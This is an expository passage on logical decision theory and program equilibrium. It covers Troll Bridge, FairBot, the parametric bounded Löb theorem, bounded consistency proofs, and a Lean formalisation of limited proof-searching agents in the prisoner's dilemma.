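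Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that reason logically about their own code. An agent that learns without reasoning about proofs crosses at once and keeps crossing if it starts out sufficiently optimistic about the bridge. The troll can still punish such agents for exploring, though, and some of them never learn to cross.

### Proposed answers

Several writers attribute these problems to the kind of conditional the agent uses. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* includes the objection that the five-and-ten problem arises only because the agent uses a logical "if" instead of a counterfactual one, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently. This diagnosis fits every case above, including DIMCID, but it doesn't provide a fix until someone specifies how a program should compute the counterfactual.

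*pitfalls with proofs* proposes that the agent keep its original expectations about crossing when its reasoning about crossing leads to a contradiction. The Troll Bridge argument then fails because the proof no longer changes what the agent expects. But the proposal gives no general rule for which conclusions the agent should carry into a counterfactual.

One candidate for such a rule used proof length, on the idea that genuine consequences of an action have shorter proofs than spurious ones. Troll Bridge began as a reply to this proposal. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version without the troll, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action yields 5. Demski describes counterfactuals based on proof length as a generalisation of the chicken rule, with the same weakness.

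*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent reason about a similar agent instead of itself, with an internal counter to tell their decisions apart. This removes the self-reference that Löb's theorem acts on. But in a game between programs that read each other's code, it also brings back JustBot's weakness. The opponent may treat the similar agent differently, and then the consequences of that agent's action are the wrong ones to consider.

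Another option is to loosen the agent's link to logic, so that a proof that the agent will act gives only a 99.9% probability that it does. The Löbian arguments then fail. Demski, quoted in *pitfalls with proofs*, calls this unprincipled. An agent whose beliefs follow its proofs more closely is better by every other standard, but here it would make worse decisions.

Demski leaves open whether to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents of this kind will remain vulnerable to it, or to reject the chicken rule. But an agent without the rule would need some other protection against spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

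## Limiting the length of the proof search

Most of the results so far concern agents that search through all the proofs in PA, and no computer can finish such a search when there is nothing to find. A FairBot that one can actually run has to stop somewhere. The simplest rule is to check only texts of at most k symbols:

```
FairBotₖ(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a PA proof of [opponent(FairBotₖ) = C]: return C
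    return D
```

There are finitely many texts of at most k symbols, so FairBotₖ always halts. It is also unexploitable for every k, because any proof it finds is an ordinary PA proof. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself is less clear. The limit seems to support the guess that both copies defect, since a proof that FairBotₖ proves that FairBotₖ proves, and so on, would never fit into k symbols. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% expected the search to end without a proof and the program to defect.

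The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported that some readers of the results for agents with unlimited computation objected to the halting oracles and doubted that everything would carry over to finite computations. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that before he wrote his own proof, people he knew expected limited agents to cooperate as well, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "a little suspicious".

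### Why Löb's theorem needs a parameter

The obvious limited version of Löb's theorem would be "if PA proves □ₖφ → φ, then PA proves φ", with some fixed number k. This is false, because PA proves □ₖφ → φ for *every* sentence φ:

- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ, and therefore the implication.
- If φ has no such proof, PA can confirm this by going through the finitely many texts of that length. So PA proves ¬□ₖφ, and again the implication.

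Taking 0 = 1 for φ, the supposed theorem would make PA inconsistent.

Critch's theorem avoids this by treating k as a variable. It concerns a formula p[k], such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy", and requires a single PA proof that covers the implication for all large k. Going through the texts separately for each k doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives infinitely many proofs.

The second difficulty is proof length. The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly turns one proof into a longer one, which doesn't matter when proofs can be any length. With a limit, we have to count the symbols at each step and check that the total stays within it.

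### What each step costs

Let lg k be the logarithm of k to base 2, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Let e(s) be the cost of verifying a proof of s symbols inside PA, meaning the number of symbols PA needs to prove that such a proof exists. Critch calls e the *proof expansion function*. The three derivability conditions then become:

1. If PA proves φ in s symbols, it proves □ₛφ in e(s) symbols.
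2. PA ⊢ □ₛ(φ → ψ) → (□ₜφ → □ᵤψ), where u = s + t + c, and c is the length of the last line that joins the two proofs.
3. PA ⊢ □ₛφ → □ᵥ□ₛφ, where v = e(s).

The fourth fact the argument uses is that if PA proves a general statement ∀k φ[k] in N symbols, it can prove φ[k] for any particular k in about N symbols plus a multiple of lg k. The extra symbols are for substituting k into the general result. N doesn't depend on k, so one general proof gives short proofs of all its instances.

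### The theorem

Critch calls the result the parametric bounded Löb theorem. Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable, and let f be an increasing computable function that outgrows e(C lg k) for every constant C. Suppose that for some number k₁

PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₙp[k] → p[k]), where n = f(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that

PA ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].

The function f gives the proof length that is enough to make p[k] true. For FairBotₖ, f(k) = k. If the verification cost e is linear, f only has to grow faster than lg k, as k, k/2 and (lg k)² all do.

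Ordinary Löb's theorem is the special case where p is a sentence φ that does not mention k, and f(k) = k. The assumption then amounts to "if φ has a proof of any length, then φ", and the conclusion is φ.

The growth requirement must hold for every constant C. Critch and colleagues define the notation with only "some positive constant", which is too weak if taken literally. Let f(k) be half of lg k, rounded down, and let p[k] be the false statement "k ≠ k". Any proof of p[k] must contain the numeral for k, which takes at least lg k symbols, so no proof fits within f(k). PA can verify this, so it proves □ₙp[k] → p[k] for all k, with n = f(k), yet p[k] is never true. Their own results are unaffected because they apply the theorem only with limits such as k and k/2.

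The theorem appeared in a journal three years after the preprint, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). Critch called it an effective version of Löb's theorem in the 2016 abstract, but here presents it as a generalisation and puts more weight on the agents being unexploitable. In Critch and colleagues' restatement of the journal theorem, e may be any increasing computable function, and if e is linear, it is enough for f to outgrow lg k, as in the preprint.

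### The proof, with lengths

The proof follows the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, but its diagonal sentence needs its own limit m on proof length. This limit depends on k and must lie between lg k and f(k), in a sense that lines 7 and 11 make precise. The parametric diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols, then p[k]".

| Line | PA proves, for all large k | Reason |
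|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ[k] ↔ (□ₘψ[k] → p[k]) | parametric diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ᵣ(ψ[k] → (□ₘψ[k] → p[k])), with r = C lg k | condition 1 applied to line 1, then writing in k |
| 3 | □ₘψ[k] → □ₛ(□ₘψ[k] → p[k]), with s = r + m + c | condition 2 |
| 4 | □ₘψ[k] → (□ᵥ□ₘψ[k] → □ₜp[k]), with v = e(m) and t = s + v + c | condition 2 again |
| 5 | □ₘψ[k] → □ᵥ□ₘψ[k] | condition 3 |
| 6 | □ₘψ[k] → □ₜp[k] | lines 4 and 5 |
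| 7 | □ₘψ[k] → □ₙp[k], with n = f(k) | t is at most f(k) |
| 8 | □ₘψ[k] → p[k] | line 7 and the assumption |
| 9 | ψ[k] | line 8 and line 1, right to left |
| 10 | □ᵤψ[k], with u = D lg k | condition 1 applied to line 9, then writing in k |
| 11 | □ₘψ[k] | u is at most m |
| 12 | p[k] | lines 8 and 11 |

Lines 7 and 11 have no counterpart in the unlimited proof. By line 6, we have a proof of p[k] with t symbols, where t is m + e(m) plus a multiple of lg k. The assumption applies only if t fits within f(k). Line 11 requires the proof of ψ[k], which takes D lg k symbols, to fit within m. The constant D is large because it must cover the whole argument up to line 9.

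So m must outgrow lg k, and f(k) must exceed m + e(m) by enough to cover the remaining terms. One can choose such an m whenever f outgrows e(C lg k) for every C, which is why the theorem requires this of f. PA must also prove both comparisons, which it can for ordinary functions such as f(k) = k.

To illustrate the two comparisons with invented numbers, suppose f(k) = k, e(s) = 10s, C and D are both 1,000, and m is the square root of k. The table leaves out the small constant c.

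| k | m | Total length t (line 7) | Does t fit within k? | D lg k (line 11) | Does it fit within m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | about 31,000 | yes | about 20,000 | no |
| 10⁹ | about 31,600 | about 378,000 | yes | about 29,900 | yes |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | about 11 million | yes | about 39,900 | yes |

At k = 10⁶ the proof fails because ψ[k] needs 20,000 symbols and m allows only 1,000. A larger m, such as 20,000, would satisfy both comparisons. From k = 10⁹ on, both hold easily, and the margins grow with k because multiplying k by 1,000 adds only about 10,000 symbols to D lg k.

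### The assumptions on the proof system

Critch assumes four things about the system in which the agents search, and an appendix by Critch and colleagues lists them.

The system must have expressions for all computable functions, as PA does, so that its formulas can refer to the agents' programs and to limits such as f(k) and m.

The system must be able to write the number k in at most a constant multiple of lg k symbols. Binary numerals meet this requirement, but unary numerals would make any sentence about FairBotₖ longer than k.

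**Abbreviations.** A proof may introduce a short name for a long expression and use it from then on. This keeps the last line in condition 2 short, since that line repeats ψ, which could be almost as long as the proof it came from. The main proof doesn't need this assumption, because its formulas keep the same form for every k, so writing them out in full adds only another multiple of lg k to the length.

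Critch and colleagues assume that e is linear, meaning that for some constant e\*, PA can verify a proof of s symbols in at most e\* × s symbols. They argue that a computer can check realistic formal proofs in linear time. But a fast check does not guarantee a short proof in PA, because PA has to describe the check as arithmetic on code numbers and prove each step, which could take many more symbols than the computer takes steps.

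Duclaux and colleagues remove this last assumption, and they do not need abbreviations either. Their proof system is PA with two extra constants for the actions C and D. They prove that it can verify a proof of s symbols with a proof whose length is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in s. Proving this bound took about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their Lean formalisation. Until then, their versions of the theorem and of FairBot's self-cooperation were conditional on it.

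e(s) can be a polynomial of degree 16 because the proof verifies only very short proofs. Verification adds only e(m) symbols to the total, and m can be far smaller than k. If m is (lg k)², for example, verification takes at most a constant multiple of (lg k)³² symbols, and k eventually outgrows any fixed power of lg k. Exponential growth would be too fast. If e(s) were 2ˢ, then e(C lg k) would be k^C, which a limit of k symbols would never outgrow.

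Ignoring constant factors, (lg k)³² stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. That figure comes from an upper bound on the work needed for verification, so FairBot may not need such a large limit.

### FairBot against its copy

Let p[k] be the sentence [FairBotₖ(FairBotₖ) = C], and let f(k) = k.

1. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. PA can verify this from the code for all k at once, so PA ⊢ ∀k (□ₖp[k] → p[k]).
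2. By the parametric theorem, there is a k₂ such that PA ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].
3. PA is sound, so two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever k is greater than k₂.

FairBotₖ returns C only after finding a proof, so step 3 also means that a proof of at most k symbols exists. The proof fits within this limit once k is large enough because the proof of the general theorem in step 2 has a fixed length N, and applying the theorem to a particular k adds a multiple of lg k. Doubling k therefore doubles the limit but adds only a constant number of symbols to the proof.

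The proof does not need the endless nesting in the regress argument, because ψ[k] refers to its own provability only once. Working upwards from small limits, as one might solve a repeated game from its last round, would also be a mistake. FairBotₖ searches only for a proof about what FairBotₖ does, so the moves of FairBots with smaller limits do not affect the result.

Swapping C and D in this argument shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other for large k.

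Other agents need f(k) to be smaller than k. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Turning a proof that both players cooperate into a proof of that implication takes a few extra lines. Critch and colleagues therefore apply the theorem with f(k) = k/2, rounded down. If the extra lines take c symbols and k is at least 2c, a proof of k/2 symbols still fits within k after they are added, so CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with FairBot when k is large.

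The theorem also covers agents that choose at random. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k, two copies of this agent both find such a proof. With q = 0.9, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1 = 0.8, or q² = 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

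### Opponents with longer code

A fixed limit creates a new weakness because FairBotₖ cannot prove anything about an opponent whose code takes more than k symbols to name. It has to prove a sentence that names the opponent by its code, and a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

A FairBot with a limit of one million symbols defects against a CooperateBot whose source code contains a comment of two million symbols. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, but the statement that it cooperates is too long for FairBot to write within its limit. If the opponent is instead another FairBot with such a comment, both defect, because the second FairBot never finds a proof that the first one cooperates. The comment prevents cooperation here because of its length, whereas a comment of any length broke cooperation between CliqueBots because it changed the text. Raising the limit k does not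 solve the problem, since for every k there are longer programs.

Critch's solution is to let the limit grow with the length ℓ of the opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function. An agent Aᵢ with parameter i is *G-fair* if PA proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most i + G(ℓ) symbols, that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot becomes G-fair if it searches proofs of up to i + G(ℓ) symbols instead of k.

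Critch proves that G-fair agents cooperate with each other if the allowance is large enough. Let f satisfy the growth requirement of the parametric theorem, and suppose G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ. If A and B are G-fair, there is an r such that Aᵢ and Bⱼ cooperate for all i and j greater than r. When the work needed for verification grows linearly, f(k) can be (lg k)². Then f(2^ℓ) is ℓ², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

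To derive this from the parametric theorem, let q[k] be the statement "for all i and j greater than k, Aᵢ and Bⱼ cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose q[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any i and j greater than k.
2. Writing i and j into this proof and keeping half of the conclusion gives a proof that Bⱼ cooperates with Aᵢ. It takes f(k) symbols, plus a multiple of lg i and a multiple of lg j.
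3. Aᵢ can find this proof. Its own parameter i covers the multiple of lg i when i is large. Bⱼ's code contains the number j, so its length ℓ is at least lg j, and G(ℓ) is more than 6f(j). That covers f(k), since j is greater than k, and also the multiple of lg j when j is large.
4. So Aᵢ cooperates with Bⱼ, and in the same way Bⱼ cooperates with Aᵢ. PA has proved, for all large k, that if q[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then q[k] is true.
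5. By the parametric theorem, PA proves q[k] for all large k.

An agent without the allowance fails at step 3. The parameter i cannot cover a proof length that depends on j, because j may be any size. With the allowance, the players do not need to agree beforehand on a limit, an implementation or a length of code. They only have to choose parameters greater than r, which depends on the two designs.

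G-fairness specifies when an agent must cooperate but not when it must defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair too. A FairBot with this allowance is both G-fair and unexploitable. This FairBot still defects against a program that would cooperate but is too hard to analyse within the limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify and does not reward "spaghetti code".

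This theorem does not cover PrudentBot, which is not G-fair because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot provably cooperates. Barasz and colleagues had claimed that all their theorems carry over to limited agents, but in 2021 they added a note that bounded analogues "have yet to be proved".

### How large k has to be

If the limit k is too small, two FairBots defect against each other. k must be at least the length of the sentence they are trying to prove. A FairBot whose formula has 1,000 characters fails with a limit of 1,000 symbols, because the numeral for that formula is already longer than the limit. Apart from easy lower bounds like this one, we know from the theorem only that a threshold exists.

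None of these papers calculates how large k must be. Critch and colleagues ask readers what two CupodBots do when k = 10¹², but the theorem they give as the answer covers only "k large", and they do not show that 10¹² is large enough. One could get a number by writing out the whole proof in a particular system and counting its symbols.

Even simpler matches may have an uncalculated threshold. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every k, since a false sentence has no proof of any length. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot for all sufficiently large k. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which PA proves every sentence that holds in all its models. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but gives no information about its length.

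Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a different worry, that the threshold might be larger than every ordinary number. PA has *non-standard models*, which satisfy all its axioms but also contain such "numbers". If the threshold were one of these, no FairBot that anyone could run would have a large enough limit, and in practice both copies would defect.

Critch's theorem asserts from outside PA, not within it as the objection assumes, that there is a number k₂ for which PA has a certain proof. That proof contains the numeral for k₂, and a finite proof can contain only the numeral of an ordinary number, so the threshold is finite in the usual sense, though it may be impractically large. Since PA is sound, what it proves is also true of the ordinary numbers.

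Even with a length limit, the search can take too long to run. The Python version by Critch and colleagues goes through every string over an alphabet of 100 printable characters, so there are 100ᵏ strings of length k. For k = 20 this is 10⁴⁰. At a billion checks a second, the search would take about 10³¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A proof about FairBot needs far more than 20 characters. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they prove what the programs do in Lean instead of running them. The sources contain no case of two FairBots completing such a search and cooperating.

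The order in which an agent tries the texts greatly affects how long the search takes, though, as Critch and colleagues point out, the theorem holds for any order. If the proof that two FairBots cooperate comes first, both programs find it and stop within a fraction of a second. But that proof refers to the details of both programs, so a proof written in advance works only for opponents the programmer anticipated. A search guided by heuristics, like those in existing proof software, might adapt the proof to each opponent.

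A heuristic search may also miss proofs. FairBot would remain unexploitable, since it would cooperate only after finding a valid proof. But step 1 of its self-play argument requires it to find every proof within the limit, or at least all those within some smaller limit that grows faster than the overhead. If the heuristic skips some short proofs, PA cannot prove that step, and cooperation is no longer guaranteed.

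Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether one can build a FairBot that uses heuristic search, halts, and cooperates with its copy on an ordinary computer, and how much the two programs can differ before this fails. They conjecture that such a FairBot can be built.

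## Proofs that another program's search fails

Two limited FairBots cooperate because each finds a short proof that the other's search succeeds. Other matches require a proof that a search fails. Against DefectBot, FairBotₖ checks every text of at most k symbols for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, finds none, and defects by default. Proving that FairBotₖ defects therefore requires proving that none of those texts is such a proof.

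PA cannot prove that an unbounded search of its own proofs fails. If the search is limited to proofs up to a fixed length, PA can prove that a failing search fails by checking the finitely many texts one at a time. But the resulting proof may be too long for an agent with a bounded search to find.

### AntiBot

One might hope that whenever a search with limit k fails, a proof of at most k symbols shows what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

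```
AntiBotₖ(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a proof of [AntiBotₖ(AntiBotₖ) = D]: return C
    return D
```

Let α be the sentence "AntiBotₖ defects against its copy".

1. Suppose α had a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBotₖ would find it and cooperate, so α would be false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so no such proof exists.
2. The search therefore fails and AntiBotₖ defects, which makes α true.
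3. PA proves α by checking all the texts, but every proof of α has more than k symbols.

The sentence α is equivalent to "α has no proof of at most k symbols". *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) calls a sentence of this form the bounded analogue of Gödel's sentence.

### Failed searches and consistency

By construction, a short proof of AntiBot's move would refute itself. The same is not true of FairBotₖ's defection against DefectBot, so a short proof of it might exist. Whether one exists depends on the consistency of PA. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no contradiction has a PA proof of at most n symbols".

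- PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects. If it also had a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, joining the two would give a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. So if Con(n) holds for an n slightly above k, FairBotₖ's search fails.
- A contradiction implies everything. If PA had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates. So if FairBotₖ's search fails, Con(n) holds for an n slightly below k.

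Proving that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot is therefore almost the same task as proving Con(k).

The difficulty comes from the proof search, not from the move being a default. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This search fails against FairBotₖ at every limit, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But FairBotₖ can cooperate only if it proves, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, a proof in PA could reproduce the comparison step by step. FairBotₖ would then find a proof for all large k, and both would cooperate.

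### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

Checking every candidate proof separately gives a very long proof of Con(n), because the number of candidates is exponential in n, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts the search for better bounds. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and asked whether polynomial length is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states both bounds for PA.

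The upper bound uses a partial definition of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but PA can define it for formulas of limited complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols. PA can then show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the proof cannot end in the false sentence 0 = 1.

AntiBot gives a version of the argument for the lower bound. As before, e(k) is the number of symbols PA needs to verify a proof of k symbols.

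1. Suppose α had a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBotₖ would cooperate, and PA could prove this in about e(k) symbols by verifying the proof that AntiBotₖ found.
2. PA would then prove both α and its negation, which gives a contradiction of about k + e(k) symbols.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 in a short argument. So if n is slightly more than k + e(k), α follows from Con(n) in a few extra lines.
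4. But α has no proof of at most k symbols. So any proof of Con(n) needs at least about k symbols.

If e(k) is a polynomial of degree d, then k is roughly n to the power 1/d, which is a bound of Friedman's form. If e(k) is 10k, the bound is about n/11.

The lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove Con(n) for all n in one proof of fixed length N. A proof of each instance would then need only N symbols plus a multiple of lg n, which for large n is less than the lower bound of n^ε.

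For one kind of proof system, Pudlák reports an improved lower bound of a constant times n/(lg n)². Ignoring the constant, this is about 2,500 symbols for n = 1,000,000. If the polynomial in the upper bound were n², that bound would be 10¹² symbols. An agent's limit of 1,000,000 symbols falls between the two, so the bounds do not determine whether the agent can find the proof.

Does Con(n) have a proof of about n symbols? Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem*, and to their knowledge it is open. The answer may depend on constant factors that the usual bounds ignore, because a proof of 2n symbols would already be too long.

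### PrudentBot with limited proofs

The limited PrudentBot by Duclaux and colleagues makes both of PrudentBot's checks in the same system, S, with the same limit:

```
PrudentBotₖ(opponent):
    if S proves [opponent(PrudentBotₖ) = C] in at most k symbols
       and S proves [opponent(DefectBot) = D] in at most k symbols: return C
    else: return D
```

When PrudentBotₖ plays FairBotₖ, the outcome is either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, because neither program cooperates with a defector. They cooperate exactly when FairBotₖ finds a proof of at most k symbols that PrudentBotₖ cooperates.

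Suppose FairBotₖ finds a proof that PrudentBotₖ cooperates. Then PrudentBotₖ cooperates, so its second check succeeded, which means S proves in at most k symbols that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. A few more lines turn this into a proof of Con(n) for an n just below k. Mutual cooperation therefore requires a proof of such a Con(n) that is only slightly longer than k symbols, and nobody knows whether one exists.

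The same holds when PrudentBotₖ plays its copy, which also defects against DefectBot only because a search fails. Six of the fourteen matches that Duclaux and colleagues list for PrudentBotₖ depend on such a proof. The table gives both cases for large k, with PrudentBotₖ's move first.

| Opponent | If the proof does not fit | If the proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| A copy of itself | D, D | C, C |
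| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot, which simulates its opponent | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

Short proofs of failed searches can also lead to defection. When such proofs exist, CupodBot and DIMDID find a proof that PrudentBot defects, so they defect too.

By default, the paper displays the outcomes for the case in which the proof does not fit. It labels this a convention, and none of its theorems assumes it. It uses the same convention for 9 of the 78 pairings among its twelve main programs and proves the outcomes of the other 69. The paper is therefore not a proof that limited PrudentBots defect against each other. It is also not established that the answer is the same for every large k, or for all six matches.

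The choice affects which pairs are program equilibria. If two copies of PrudentBotₖ defect, each player earns 1. One player could instead submit a program that defects if its opponent's source text matches DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. For large k, PrudentBotₖ can follow this comparison to prove that the program cooperates with PrudentBotₖ and defects against DefectBot, so the two cooperate and earn 2 each. Two PrudentBots that defect against each other are therefore not in equilibrium.

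The unlimited PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1 for its second check. A limited PrudentBot could do the same, searching PA in its first check and PA+1 in its second. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so a single general proof shows that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols, so the second check succeeds for all large k. PA can verify this, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the limited PrudentBot and FairBotₖ cooperate with each other, as do two copies of the limited PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues do not include this version in their library. They write that limited agents have no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit, which is true in their framework, where every program searches S.

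Raising only the second check's limit might also work, since Pudlák's upper bound makes the missing proof at most polynomially long. It would probably not work against a FairBot that searches PA+1, because PA would then have to prove the bounded consistency of PA+1. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory one step stronger. Such conjectures are hard to settle because, as Pudlák points out, proving that a sufficiently weaker theory has no polynomial-length proofs of this kind would also prove P ≠ NP.

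### FairBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large limits, as without a limit, FairBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, but they had no proof.

They considered an argument from symmetry. CupodBot is FairBot with C and D exchanged, so the two should make opposite moves, and since FairBot is unexploitable, FairBot must be the one that defects. They rejected it because exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof that a program returns C might be shorter than the corresponding proof for D.

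Duclaux and colleagues make the argument valid by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. S is PA with two extra constants, here called coop and def, and the axiom

(coop = 0 ∧ def = 1) ∨ (coop = 1 ∧ def = 0).

S does not determine which constant is 0 and which is 1. It also contains a second copy of the axiom with the constants swapped.

Now take any proof in S and exchange coop and def throughout. Logical steps remain valid, because no rule of logic treats the two constants differently. The axioms of PA stay the same, since they do not mention the constants, and each copy of the new axiom becomes the other. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly as many symbols. The outcome of the match follows:

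1. FairBotₖ searches for a proof of "CupodBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ".
2. Exchanging the actions, in the programs as well, turns this sentence into "FairBotₖ defects against CupodBotₖ". This is the sentence that CupodBotₖ tries to prove.
3. Proofs of the two sentences come in pairs of equal length, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CupodBotₖ would defect even though FairBotₖ had proved that it cooperates. Soundness excludes this.
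5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBotₖ defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates.

Neither program has to prove that the other's search fails, so the bounded consistency problem does not arise. The argument also holds for every k, whereas the results based on Löb's theorem hold only above an unknown threshold.

### Naming programs so that the exchange works

Step 2 requires that swapping coop and def in a sentence also swaps the programs it mentions. This fails if the sentence names a program by its code number, because a numeral does not contain coop or def. Suppose FairBotₖ has code number 57 and CupodBotₖ has 91. Swapping coop and def in "program 91 returns coop on input 57" gives "program 91 returns def on input 57", which is still about CupodBotₖ's move.

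Worse, S could not prove either sentence, because anything S proves must hold whichever constant is 0, and program 91 returns only one of the two numbers. With numerals as names, FairBotₖ could not even prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the constants into the names. They define a function reval(u, w, x), which takes the program with code number x, replaces the action 0 with u and the action 1 with w throughout, and returns the code number of the result. Both programs get names based on 57, the smaller of their two numbers:

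| Name | Program named if coop = 0, def = 1 | Program named if coop = 1, def = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| reval(coop, def, 57) | FairBotₖ | CupodBotₖ |
| reval(def, coop, 57) | CupodBotₖ | FairBotₖ |

Swapping the constants turns each name into the other. Programs may also search for sentences about whether another sentence is provable, and that inner sentence needs the same kind of name.

The two searches succeed or fail together at every k only because the exchange preserves length exactly. That requires both copies of the axiom, the special names, and a measure of length that counts every symbol equally. If the exchange in some other system made proofs up to ten symbols longer, the argument would rule out proofs of at most k − 10 symbols, but one search might still succeed with a proof of between k − 9 and k symbols.

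Critch and colleagues did not specify a proof system, and Duclaux and colleagues claim to have settled the problem only for S. The result for unlimited searches makes a different outcome in ordinary PA seem unlikely, but the exchange argument does not rule it out.

### The other open problems from 2022

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, and Duclaux and colleagues address four of them.

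| Problem | Question | Status in S |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | FairBot against CupodBot | Settled: FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k |
| 5 | CupodBot against CIMCIC | Open: three outcomes remain |
| 6 | FairBot against DIMCID | Settled: both defect, for large k |
| 9 | Is there a limited PrudentBot? | Yes, but six of its matches depend on an open question |

Problem 6 follows from the theorem that DIMCID defects against every program.

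In Problem 5, CIMCIC plays CupodBot. Both cooperate if CIMCIC can prove, within its limit, that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's. Otherwise CIMCIC defects, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The new result is that either proof would also yield a proof of bounded consistency barely longer than k. The exchange argument does not help because CIMCIC's mirror image is DIMDID, not CupodBot.

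Problem 10, which they do not address, also involves a failed search. Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They ask for an agent that cooperates if it proves mutual cooperation, defects if it fails to prove that but proves mutual defection, and encroaches if it proves neither. The second search matters only if the first has failed, so a proof of mutual defection must somehow take that failure into account.

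### The Lean formalizations

Proofs in this area are long and easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean 4, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean allows the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but their formalization never uses it and adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

It encodes the programs, the sentences they search for, and the system S with its proofs and their lengths. An evaluator defines what each program does against each opponent, and its search step checks whether a short enough proof exists. Each outcome is a theorem that holds either for every k or for all sufficiently large k. If a match depends on a proof whose existence is unsettled, the theorem gives the outcome in each case.

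The formalization contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months. The authors designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. Lean's kernel checks proofs the same way whoever wrote them, so the use of AI does not make them less reliable.

Readers still have to check the definitions themselves. The authors identify ten on which every result rests:

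- the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, and the limited box;
- the code numbers of programs, and the names of programs and of formulas;
- the templates for the sentences that programs search for, and the exact sentence that each search tests;
- the substitution of players into simulated programs, and the evaluator.

They also rely on Foundation, an existing Lean library that supplies first-order arithmetic and Gödel numbering.

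The kernel would accept correct proofs even about a badly chosen definition. A proof that something exists may give a specific term as its example. If the definition of proof length ignored such terms, infinitely many proofs could count as short, and a search limited by length would no longer be finite. The paper's definition counts these terms, and the paper proves that only finitely many proofs fit within any limit.

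The kernel also cannot determine whether a theorem answers the intended question. Levine describes this as a typical failure of automated provers, which may correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Here, the kernel confirms what PrudentBotₖ does, but not whether a program that uses S for both checks is the limited PrudentBot that Critch and colleagues had in mind.

The proof searches in ModalAgents, Berns's Lean library of modal agents, have no limit, so the library does not deal with proof lengths or thresholds for k. The two libraries therefore cover different agents, and a theorem about PrudentBot in one does not carry over to the other.

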